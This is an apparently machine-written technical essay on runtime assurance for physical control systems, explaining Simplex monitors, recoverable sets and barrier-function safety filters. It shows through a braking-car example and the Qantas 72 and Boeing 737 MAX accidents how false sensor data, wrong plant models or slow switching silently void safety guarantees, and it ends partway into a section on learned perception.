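# Assumptions Whose Failure Silently Voids Runtime Assurance Guarantees

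## How runtime assurance works and what its guarantee assumes

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a physical system safe while an unverified controller runs it. A monitor checks the system's measured state and hands control to a trusted fallback when that state comes too close to danger. The fallback is a simpler controller or a fixed emergency manoeuvre. The unverified controller is often a neural network or another machine-learned model. It is untrusted in the sense that the safety argument does not depend on how well it performs.

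Military aviation already relies on the method. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) report in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the pilot was the untrusted controller. A neural network could fill the same role, because the monitor's test depends on the aircraft's predicted path and the terrain below it.

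Learned controllers have made the method more attractive because they are often too complex for a rigorous safety proof and developers retrain them frequently. If the proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, a developer can replace the network without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this separation as the architecture's main appeal. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but some confidence in the untrusted controller is still necessary.

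The guarantee holds only if five conditions are met. The monitor needs a correct state estimate, meaning correct values for the position, speed and other quantities that the system computes from its sensors. The plant model, the equations that describe how the controlled system (the plant) responds to commands, must be right. Outside influences and remaining model error must stay within a stated disturbance bound. The fallback must be able to bring the system out of danger. The switching delay, the total time from a dangerous change in the true state until the fallback takes effect, must be no longer than the designer allowed for. When one of these conditions fails, the monitor can keep reporting that the system is safe.

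### The Simplex architecture

The most common form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and three co-authors presented in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

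The untrusted controller and the fallback each receive the plant's state and compute a command. The monitor tests whether the plant is about to leave the region from which the fallback can still save it. A switch passes on the untrusted controller's command unless the monitor detects this danger, in which case it passes on the fallback's. Designers must also decide when to give control back. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, while other designs return control as soon as the danger condition lapses, or wait for a human operator. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone does not qualify.

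### Safe set, recoverable set and trigger condition

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its fallback is full braking, which slows it by 8 m/s every second. The safe set contains all states in which no harm has occurred, so the car is in it until it hits the wall. A monitor that tested only for this would be useless. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic difficulty of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. Looking one step ahead helps little. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) observes that physical systems have inertia, and by the next state it may already be too late for a correction.

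What matters is the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep the system in the safe set. For a car at distance d from the wall and with speed v, braking at rate b, these are the states with

d ≥ v² / (2b).

At 20 m/s and 8 m/s² the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. A car 20 m from the wall at that speed is intact and certain to crash. (Readers who turn to Hobbs and colleagues will find other names there: their "constraint set" is the safe set, and their "safe set" is the recoverable set.)

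The monitor cannot wait until 25 m, because the switch takes time. With a switching delay of 0.1 s the car covers another 2 m before the brakes bite. The trigger condition, the test on the estimated state that makes the monitor intervene, is therefore

estimated distance ≤ v² / (2b) + v × 0.1 s,

which comes to 27 m at 20 m/s. This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. A proof that covers every possible untrusted controller must also allow for one that accelerates in that tenth of a second, and at 3 m/s² this would add about 0.8 m.

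The formula above is short because the example is simple. For a real aircraft or robot, engineers find the recoverable set in one of two ways. They can compute it before deployment and store it, so that the check at run time requires little computation, but the stored set is usually much smaller than the true one. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state, many times a second, and test whether the simulated path ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that these simulated paths grow more sensitive to noise as they get longer. Both methods depend on the plant model, so an error in the model distorts the results of either one.

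### Safety filters

A switch from full throttle to full braking is abrupt, and engineers often prefer a safety filter, a form of runtime assurance that corrects each command only as much as safety requires. Many safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero on the boundary of the recoverable set and positive inside it, and for which some permitted command always satisfies

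dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. Far from it h is large and nearly any command will do; on the boundary h is zero, so h may not fall any further. At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem: among all commands that satisfy the condition, it picks the one closest to what the untrusted controller asked for.

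For the car, h can be the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/(2b). With γ = 1 per second, the condition caps the acceleration at b(h/v − 1). At 50 m and 20 m/s, h is 25 m and the untrusted controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the same speed, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder at 35 m, and at the full 8 m/s² at 25 m.

Some filters need no separate fallback, but they assume that a command satisfying the condition always exists within the limits of the brakes, motors or control surfaces. This is another form of the assumption about the fallback. Other filters build the recoverable set from the simulated path of a fallback; *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such designs and places them under one abstraction. Filters and switches feel different to a passenger but rest on the same kind of proof.

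### The proof and the five assumptions

The argument for safety is an induction over time, and it is short enough to give in full outline.

1. The system starts in the recoverable set, far enough inside it that the monitor has no reason to intervene.
2. At each check the monitor applies the trigger condition to the state estimate. If the condition does not fire, the true state lies in the recoverable set with a margin to spare. This inference needs the assumption about the state estimate: the estimate must equal the true state, or differ from it by no more than the margin allows.
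3. Until the fallback takes effect, the untrusted controller may issue any command at all. The state can move only so far in that time. To say how far, the designer needs the switching delay, which limits the time, and also the plant model and the disturbance bound, which limit how much the state can change within it.
4. When the fallback takes effect, the state is therefore still in the recoverable set, and by the definition of that set the fallback keeps it in the safe set from then on. At this point the proof assumes that the real fallback does what the fallback in the proof does. The plant model and the disturbance bound enter a second time, because the designer used both to work out which states are recoverable.

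The guarantee assumes nothing about the quality of the untrusted controller. It therefore holds whatever that controller does, but it depends entirely on the other components.

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues turned this outline into a rule and proved it with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The rule uses a safety property S, a monitoring condition M and a property G that describes the states from which the fallback can succeed. S always holds if three conditions are met. First, S and at least one of M and G hold at the start. Second, if the untrusted system starts from a safe state and runs for at most a fixed time after the last successful check of M, it ends in a state where S still holds, and where G also holds if M has failed. Third, from any state where G holds, the fallback preserves S for as long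 as it runs.

Slagel and colleagues tried the rule on a car that must stop before a wall, specifying nothing about the untrusted controller except an upper limit on acceleration. They discovered how short the interval between checks had to be when they tried to complete the proof. The car keeps moving between checks, so the trigger condition must allow for the worst case, in which one check comes just before M fails and the next comes a full interval later. A designer working informally could easily have left that interval out.

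Mehmood and colleagues prove a theorem that sounds stronger. In their design, the monitor always stores one command sequence that it has already found to be safe forever, and it accepts a new plan only after checking that the plan is safe too, so the fallback needs no advance proof. The system is then safe "regardless of the outputs" of both controllers. But the monitor checks a plan by simulating it or computing all the states it could reach, and both methods require an accurate model of the system. They consider this requirement not overly burdensome because conventional control theory also needs such a model. Runtime assurance is indeed no worse off than older methods in this respect, but that gives no reason to think the model is right on a particular wet road.

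The five assumptions are not a complete list. Step 1 of the proof also requires a good starting state, and Wan and colleagues add a no-bypass rule, which means the untrusted controller can reach the motors or brakes only through the monitor. Given that rule and a valid design-time proof, they derive an upper bound on the probability of a violation that stays the same even if an adversary replaces the untrusted controller in mid-run. They also show how a monitor can lose this property even when no component is faulty. Suppose the monitor wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands, and the untrusted controller proposes another command each time one is rejected, as modern planners normally do. If the errors are independent and all the proposals are unsafe, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. The safety argument fails because it rests on an unstated assumption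 that the 5% error rate for a single proposal is also the error rate of the whole system.

### From a guarantee about a model to one about a real system

The proof above is about a mathematical model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the exact relation between such a proof and the machine on the road:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The model m, together with design-time material x such as training data and calibration logs, satisfies an abstract guarantee Ĝ. The real system w in its real environment e should satisfy the corresponding guarantee G. A is a set of assumptions about m, x, w and e, which are written together as u. If A holds, the guarantee about the model carries over to the real system. If A fails, we can't conclude anything about the real system from the formula. Hobbs and colleagues likewise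 note that when a real system deviates significantly from its plant model, the safety guarantees derived from that model are invalid.

Recent theorems are explicitly conditional in this way. *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026) proves that the state stays in the safe set over a time interval if the estimation error stays in a given set throughout that interval. Much of the technical work in the field widens such conditions by adding margins for estimation error, as in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), or by including disturbance bounds when computing reachable states, but the resulting theorems are still conditional. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), every earlier statement of the guarantee known to its authors assumes that the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random, which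 excludes errors chosen by an attacker.

Li and colleagues examined the assumptions stated in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes. Of the papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and tagged each assumption with one or more subjects, for a total of 637 tags. Modelling accounts for 53.8% of the tags, external constraints such as the environment and possible faults for 19.0%, physical matters such as actuator limits, timing and starting conditions for 18.7%, and sensing and perception for 8.5%. Perception assumptions were less prominent behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of feasibility or performance, although missing an obstacle is primarily a safety problem.

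The 8.5% figure is uncertain. Li and colleagues assigned the tags by hand, and they concede that their broad tag for system abstraction, which covers 35.5% of the total, may include assumptions that belong under sensing. Page limits may also have led authors to omit assumptions they took for granted. The survey excluded security, real-time scheduling and interaction with humans, so it provides little evidence about forged sensor signals or late switches. Still, if a paper assumes good sensing without stating it, people who rely on the paper are unlikely to check that assumption. One paper in the survey does state its sensing assumption. It proves safety only when at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, and an engineer can test whether a real sensor meets that condition.

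Current designs also have gaps, some of which their papers acknowledge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a variant of Simplex with several fallbacks, and leaves accounting for wheel slip and actuator latency in its verified bounds to future work. In the terms used above, wheel slip concerns the plant model and actuator latency concerns the switching delay.

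### What happens to the car when one assumption fails

The car's monitor intervenes when the estimated distance to the wall falls to 27 m. This threshold is based on exact measurements, braking at 8 m/s², a level road and a delay of 0.1 s. If all four assumptions hold, the car stops exactly at the wall. The table shows how fast the car hits the wall when one assumption fails and the monitor is unchanged. The impact speed v is calculated from v² = 20² − 2 × (actual braking) × (distance left when braking begins).

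| Assumption that fails | True situation | Distance left when braking begins | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As designed | 25 m | 0 m/s |
| State estimate | Sensor over-reads the distance by 3 m | 22 m | 6.9 m/s |
| Plant model | Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 25 m | 14.1 m/s |
| Disturbance bound | Slope takes 1 m/s² off the braking | 25 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Switching delay | Delay is 0.5 s | 17 m | 11.3 m/s |
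| Fallback | No brakes | 25 m | 20 m/s |

Small errors have large effects here. If a slope reduces braking by one eighth, the car hits the wall at more than a third of its initial speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres and this car reaches the wall before it can cover them.

The obvious repair is an earlier trigger. If the sensor may over-read by up to ε, the slope may take up to w off the braking, and the delay may last up to τ, the monitor has to act at

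ε + vτ + v² / (2(b − w)).

To allow for each failure in the table separately, the monitor would have to intervene at 30 m for the sensor, 52 m for the weak brakes, about 31 m for the slope and 35 m for the delay. No distance is enough for a car without brakes. To allow for the other four failures together, the monitor would have to intervene at about 80 m, three times the original distance, and it would interrupt many approaches that were never dangerous.

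Such interventions can also lead users to turn the system off. In the work on Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb with no collision imminent, would probably be enough for pilots to do so. The designers therefore aimed for a manoeuvre that starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The need to avoid false interventions leads designers to reduce margins towards the minimum that the assumptions permit. A margin also covers only the error it was designed for. With a 3 m margin for sensor error, the car still hits the wall at 5.7 m/s if the reading is 5 m too long.

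### Silent failures and voided guarantees

The monitor makes the same calculation in all six rows of the table. It outputs "safe" at estimated distances of 40 m, 30 m and 28 m, which exceed the 27 m threshold by 13 m, 3 m and 1 m, and it intervenes at 27 m. The trigger condition depends only on the estimated distance, the estimated speed and two constants, 8 m/s² and 0.1 s. Worn brakes and a slow switch change none of these four values, and neither does a slope if the untrusted controller holds the speed at 20 m/s. A faulty sensor does change the estimated distance, but the monitor responds to an estimate of 27 m in the same way whether or not it is accurate.

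Each of these is a silent failure, meaning that an assumption no longer holds and nothing in the system that depends on it raises an alarm. Hobbs and colleagues define a missed detection as the monitor's failure to detect an imminent violation. The car's monitor misses a detection in every faulty case, because it still outputs "safe" after the car has left the set of states from which its actual fallback, with its actual delay, could save it. With the weak brakes, the car leaves that set at 52 m, well over a second before the monitor acts.

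Some of the failures become visible once the fallback is running. An accelerometer would show within a fraction of a second that the car is slowing at 4 m/s² instead of the modelled 8 m/s², but by then the car is 25 m from the wall and no better manoeuvre is available. The sensor error stays undetected even while the fallback is running. At impact, the car is travelling at 6.9 m/s and its estimated distance to the wall is still 3 m, which is exactly the distance it would need to stop.

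To catch such a failure in time, a system needs an assumption monitor, a separate runtime check on whether an assumption of the safety proof still holds. Auto GCAS has checks of this type. They look for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for data outside a reasonable range, partly so that a failed navigation unit cannot make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. They would miss an error within that range, such as a reported distance of 27 m when the true distance is 24 m. Detecting a failure shows that the guarantee no longer holds but does not restore it. If a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS fails, the requirements forbid an automatic recovery, and the pilot flies on without protection.

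A guarantee is voided when its assumptions no longer hold, whether or not an accident follows. In the formula of Li and colleagues, the assumptions imply safety, but a failed assumption does not imply harm. Wan and colleagues make the same distinction for single commands, since a command that lacks a certificate of safety need not cause a violation. Two errors can cancel, as when the sensor over-reads by 3 m but the brakes deliver 10 m/s², and the car stops 2 m short of the wall. An accident can also happen under a valid guarantee if the designer's specification does not cover the harm, for instance when a truck hits the car from behind after it has stopped correctly at the wall.

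A clean safety record therefore doesn't show that the guarantee holds. A fleet of these cars, all with brakes at half strength, could go years without a collision if their untrusted controllers always began to slow down at 60 m and stopped a few metres short of the wall. The monitors would never need to intervene. The guarantee would be void the whole time, but the first evidence of this would come only when an untrusted controller failed to brake.

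## Qantas flight 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX: protection systems acting on false sensor data

The Airbus A330 of Qantas flight 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX are relevant here because both had automatic functions that overrode the pilots based on a wrong state estimate, and because official investigators examined both. Neither aircraft had a learned controller. In the example of the car and the wall, a faulty sensor made the monitor act too late, but on these aircraft a false reading made a protection function act when there was no danger, and the action itself injured or killed people.

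In both cases, the false data was about the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a limit, beyond which the air no longer follows the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. Lowering the nose corrects this, so a protection function pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too high. If the measurement is falsely high, the function pushes down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally.

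### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reconstructs the flight. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply other systems with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. One began to send short spikes of false data, and two minutes later the flight computers commanded the nose down.

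The command lasted less than two seconds and the aircraft descended only 690 feet, but almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The A330's flight computers use the pilot's sidestick input to calculate how far to move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Two functions could add a nose-down command if the angle of attack was too high. One protected against a stall and could contribute about 4° of elevator movement in the conditions of that flight. The other compensated for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, and could contribute 6°. In the first pitch-down, both functions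 contributed their maximum. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

These protection systems are close to runtime assurance as defined earlier. The pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller, the angle-of-attack threshold is the trigger condition, and the nose-down command is the fallback.

### How one faulty unit got past the checks

For most quantities, the A330's computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single false value cannot change much. Airbus could not use the median for the angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from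 each side, and added three rules.

1. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as value 1 or value 2 crossed the threshold, the computers stopped using the current values and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average for one sample. They did not check it against the median, and they did not apply the usual limit on how fast the figure could change. Normal processing then resumed.

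Together, the rules handle most errors. If a value stays wrong, the computers reject the unit after one second, so by 1.2 seconds they are averaging the two remaining units. A single short spike has ended by 1.2 seconds, so the fresh sample is correct. The rules fail if the value is wrong, recovers within a second, and is wrong again when the 1.2 seconds run out.

Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movements of the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

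| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | Correct | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | False | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s later, during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 0.4 s after that, spike ends | Correct | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

Two of the safeguards worked badly here. The limit on the rate of change normally stops a sudden false value from having much effect. In this case the system had already accepted the false value, and the limit slowed the return to the correct one, which is why a spike of under a second could block the captain's commands for 1.8 seconds. The other safeguard, a range check, switched the system to a simpler control mode without the stall protection if the angle in use fell outside the range from −10° to +30°. The false reading of 50.6° was far outside this range, but the computers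 applied the check to the average, which was 26°. A false reading above about 58° would have pushed the average past 30° and removed the stall protection's share of the command, so the aircraft would have pitched down more gently.

The coincidence only required a half-second spike to begin at some point in the half-second before the held value expired, so the spikes did not have to be exactly 1.2 seconds apart. This was not so unlikely for a unit that produced spikes frequently. However, the ATSB found only three occasions in more than 128 million hours of operation when a unit behaved this way.

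### Alarms that pointed to the wrong component

The faulty unit marked most of its inertial data as invalid, but it sent the angle-of-attack spikes as valid. Many of its false values probably arose when its processor labelled one quantity's value as another quantity. The unit checked whether its outputs were within an allowed range, but the mislabelling happened after that check, and most of the spikes would have passed it anyway.

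In the two minutes before the first pitch-down, the autopilot disconnected and the crew received stall warnings, overspeed warnings and a stream of caution messages. Switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have prevented the pitch-down, but the crew received no message instructing them to do so, and the ATSB concluded that they had no reason to suspect a threat to the flight controls. A failure can therefore be silent despite many alarms, if none of them identifies the assumption that has failed.

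The flight computers' self-checks also misidentified the source of the problem. Each computer had two channels that calculated the same command independently and compared results. Their clocks were deliberately unsynchronised, so during the spikes they sampled the false data at slightly different times and calculated different commands. The system attributed the mismatch to a fault in the computer and passed control to another one, which received the same data and ran the same algorithm. A replacement computer was in control at the second pitch-down. The system eventually recorded faults against all three primary flight computers, although the false data came from the air data unit.

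Airbus had also assigned separate teams to write the software for the two channels, to guard against programming errors. But both teams worked from the same flawed specification, so two correct implementations would both accept the bad sample.

### How the flaw arose and how serious it was

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. It had first used the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm, which had no 1.2-second memory. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares its flight control design with the A330, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong. They outvoted the correct sensor on the left, so the computers rejected the correct unit. Airbus redesigned the algorithm in response. Its engineers judged 1.2 seconds to be the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so they required a fresh one at that point, which left the aircraft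 open to false data.

The safety assessment covered this outcome, an automatic pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous", a category that includes serious injury to a small proportion of the occupants. But it identified only one way this could happen, with two air data units giving false values at once, and calculated the probability as below one in a billion per flight hour. That calculation may well have been right for that case. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure, and Airbus concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single unit.

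More testing would probably not have helped, because nobody would have chosen to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem. The ATSB thought a systematic study of every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have found the flaw. Such a study is hard for a whole flight control system but feasible for a small change to one algorithm.

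Between 1992 and 2009, A330 and A340 aircraft flew more than 28 million hours, and Qantas flight 72 was the only known case in which false data from one unit caused a pitch-down. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ cases per flight hour, within the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous effect. The ATSB judged it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to the loss of an aircraft. Below 500 feet, the stall protection could not respond to such spikes, because it required a high reading to last two seconds and the computers would reject a false reading after one second. In simulations of a false command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even when the pilots did nothing.

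However, one event in 28 million hours is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical method, the true rate could be anywhere between about 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the upper end of that range exceeds the regulatory limit. Airbus's own target for this failure was stricter, at 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 28 million hours also include aircraft with air data units from another manufacturer.

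The same unit had already failed on this aircraft in September 2006, when it sent spikes for half an hour. There were false stall warnings but no reported effect on the flight path. Whether the spikes caused a false pitch-down depended on their timing. Maintenance staff tested the unit afterwards, found nothing wrong and left it in service.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed the associated fault. When a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way on 27 December 2008, the crew switched it off within 28 seconds and there was no pitch-down. According to the ATSB (2011), the permanent fix removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for oscillation in each unit's angle of attack. A unit that fails the check is excluded as a source of air data for the rest of the flight. The new check is an assumption monitor, since it tests whether the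 sensor data are credible. But rejecting one unit leaves only two, and if those disagree, there is no third to compare them with.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* states that a similar malfunction brought down a second 737 MAX five months later, after which authorities grounded the type worldwide. The second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

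Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high, according to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. At a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that balances the aircraft in pitch. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not detect a disagreement between them.

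Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Maintenance and training also contributed. AVweb's *Lion Air* mentions an undetected sensor miscalibration, inadequate documentation for pilots, and weak crew coordination.

Ethiopian investigators reached a similar conclusion about flight 302, on which a broken sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high and MCAS repeatedly moved the stabiliser to push it down. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, agreed that false values had caused the repeated commands, but disputed other parts of the Ethiopian report. It found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane, and objected that the report omitted the evidence for this.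 It also called the report's criticism of the MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticised the report for neglecting the crew's role. These disputes are about why the sensor failed and how the pilots might have coped, not about whether its false readings led to the repeated nose-down commands.

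MCAS differed from runtime assurance proper. It was designed to give the aircraft a certain handling quality and did not test whether the aircraft was about to leave a recoverable set. Unlike Auto GCAS, it had no fallback that took over and flew the aircraft to a safe condition. It only added a nose-down movement to whatever the pilots were doing. There was also no proof that the aircraft would stay safe whatever the pilots commanded. Like runtime assurance, however, it had a trigger condition on an estimated state and the authority to act against the person flying.

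Boeing assumed that if the system activated falsely, the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it in time. AVweb lists wrong assumptions about pilot response among the design faults behind the Lion Air crash. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, in its *Preliminary Report* (2019), records that the left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started when the sensor value became false and continued until near the end of the flight. The same sensor fault thus triggered the wrong intervention and made it harder for the pilots to correct. A safety case that multiplies the probability of a false activation by the probability of a poor pilot response, as if the two were independent, would understate the risk.

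Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The comparison cannot show which sensor is right, so the aircraft must fly without MCAS after a disagreement. This tradeoff makes sense if losing the function is less dangerous than a false activation. A function whose absence could cause a crash would need a third sensor or another way to determine which reading is correct.

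### How a false estimate turns protection into a hazard

Suppose a protection function pushes the nose down whenever the estimated angle of attack reaches a limit α_max, and the sensor adds an error e to the true angle α. The trigger condition is

α + e ≥ α_max.

When the angle-of-attack sensor is correct, the function lowers the nose until the angle falls below the limit, α_max, and then stops. If the sensor reads too high by a constant error e, the function stops only when the true angle falls below α_max − e. With a limit of 12° and an error of 20°, the true angle must fall below −8°, where the air meets the wing from above and pushes the aircraft down. If the sensor is stuck at a value above the limit, no movement of the aircraft can lower the reading, so the function can activate repeatedly.

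This accounts for much of the difference between the two cases. On Qantas 72, the false value lasted less than a second and the system could move the elevator only by a fixed maximum, so the aircraft soon recovered. On the 737 MAX, the error persisted, and each MCAS activation, though limited, could add to the previous one. Limiting each intervention gives little protection if interventions can accumulate, which is why the redesign restricts their number.

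The induction proof for runtime assurance covers any takeover within the recoverable set, but it does not exclude this kind of harm. Some unnecessary interventions are only a nuisance, as when the car brakes at 60 m from the wall instead of 27 m. Others can be dangerous, for two reasons. First, the fallback usually relies on the same state estimate as the monitor. If the estimate is false, the real fallback no longer does what the fallback in the proof does, and it may steer the system out of the recoverable set. Second, the definition of safety may leave out some harms. The pitch-down of Qantas 72 kept the aircraft away from a stall, as the protection was meant to do. A safe set that contains every unstalled state would include the aircraft throughout, even while its passengers were hitting the ceiling.

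False interventions also complicate the standard remedy for sensor error, which is to act earlier by some margin. If the error can be as large as ε in either direction, a monitor that must never miss a stall has to act as soon as the reading reaches α_max − ε. It may then act when the true angle is only α_max − 2ε. For a car on an empty road, acting early makes the trip somewhat slower and less comfortable. If the intervention can itself cause injury, a larger margin reduces the risk of a missed stall but increases the risk of injury from a false intervention, and when the error is large enough, no threshold is acceptable. The designer then has to improve the estimate or make the intervention gentler.

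The A330's designers had placed some restrictions on when its protections could act. They required two seconds of high readings near the ground, and they disabled the pitch-up compensation at lower speeds and with the landing gear or flaps extended. Such restrictions weaken the protection when the danger is real. If an aircraft approaches a stall at 400 feet, the protection responds two seconds later than it would higher up.

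These failures do not show that aircraft would be safer without automatic protection. Airbus pointed out to the ATSB that modern aircraft with complex control systems have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. Engines, navigation and training have also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the protection functions, but it is a reason not to judge them by their failures alone.

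### What voting among sensors can and cannot do

Voting means combining several redundant sensors so that the majority prevails over a faulty one. With three sensors and at most one false value, the median always lies within the range of the two correct values, because it is either one of them or a false value that falls between them and does little harm. This holds for errors of any size and any pattern over time. On Qantas 72 the other two units worked normally throughout, so a plain median would have stayed near 2.3° while the average jumped to 26°.

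Voting brings a large gain if faults are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sensors has a probability p = 10⁻⁵ of giving a false value in a given hour. The probability that at least two do so in the same hour is about

3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is below the one-in-a-billion level that regulators call "extremely improbable". Now suppose that one fault in a hundred has a cause that affects all three sensors. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would barely reduce it. The result depends almost entirely on the share of common causes, which is the figure that engineers find hardest to measure.

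A single cause can make several sensors wrong at once. On the A340's test flight in 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were on the same side of the fuselage and met the same disturbed air, so their votes were not independent and the majority was wrong. Ice is another example. The ATSB notes that on several A330 and A340 flights near large clouds, the three air data units gave different airspeeds, and that investigators have associated this with ice blocking the airspeed probes. An attacker who can falsify several sensors together defeats the vote in the same way. How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate depends on how many it has and what information it has about their errors.

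Engineers can reduce common-cause sensor failures by placing sensors apart, using different designs, or comparing a reading with a different physical quantity. The ATSB mentions comparing angle of attack with pitch, the angle of the nose to the horizon, as one feature that could have prevented the Qantas accident or reduced its effect. In level cruise the two angles should be nearly equal, so a jump in measured angle of attack from 2.3° to 50.6° with no movement of the nose would stand out. The angles normally differ in a steep climb or strong vertical gusts, so the check needs a tolerance wide enough to allow for that. Each added check also adds rules that can interact in unforeseen ways.

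Qantas 72 is an example of such an interaction. Only one unit was faulty, a failure that having three units is meant to handle. But the output of the A330's algorithm depended on the order and timing of past readings as well as on the current ones. A median is calculated afresh from each set of readings, so its guarantee covers every pattern of errors in one sensor. That guarantee no longer applied once Airbus added a holding period and an unchecked sample at the end of it, so the algorithm needed its own safety argument covering sequences of readings.

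## Cars and robots whose safety controllers receive false perception

A car has no instrument that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle as directly as the vane on an aircraft's fuselage measures the angle of attack. Its cameras return pixels, and its LiDAR, which times the reflections of laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. Software has to work out which of these belong to an object in the car's path. In automated vehicles, that software is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, in which case the "estimated distance" in the monitor's trigger condition is the network's output.

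### How the monitor comes to depend on a learned detector

If the monitor gets its distances from the same detector as the untrusted controller, the safety argument still depends on a learned component. If the detector misses a parked truck, the controller drives towards it, and the monitor outputs "safe" because its data contain no truck.

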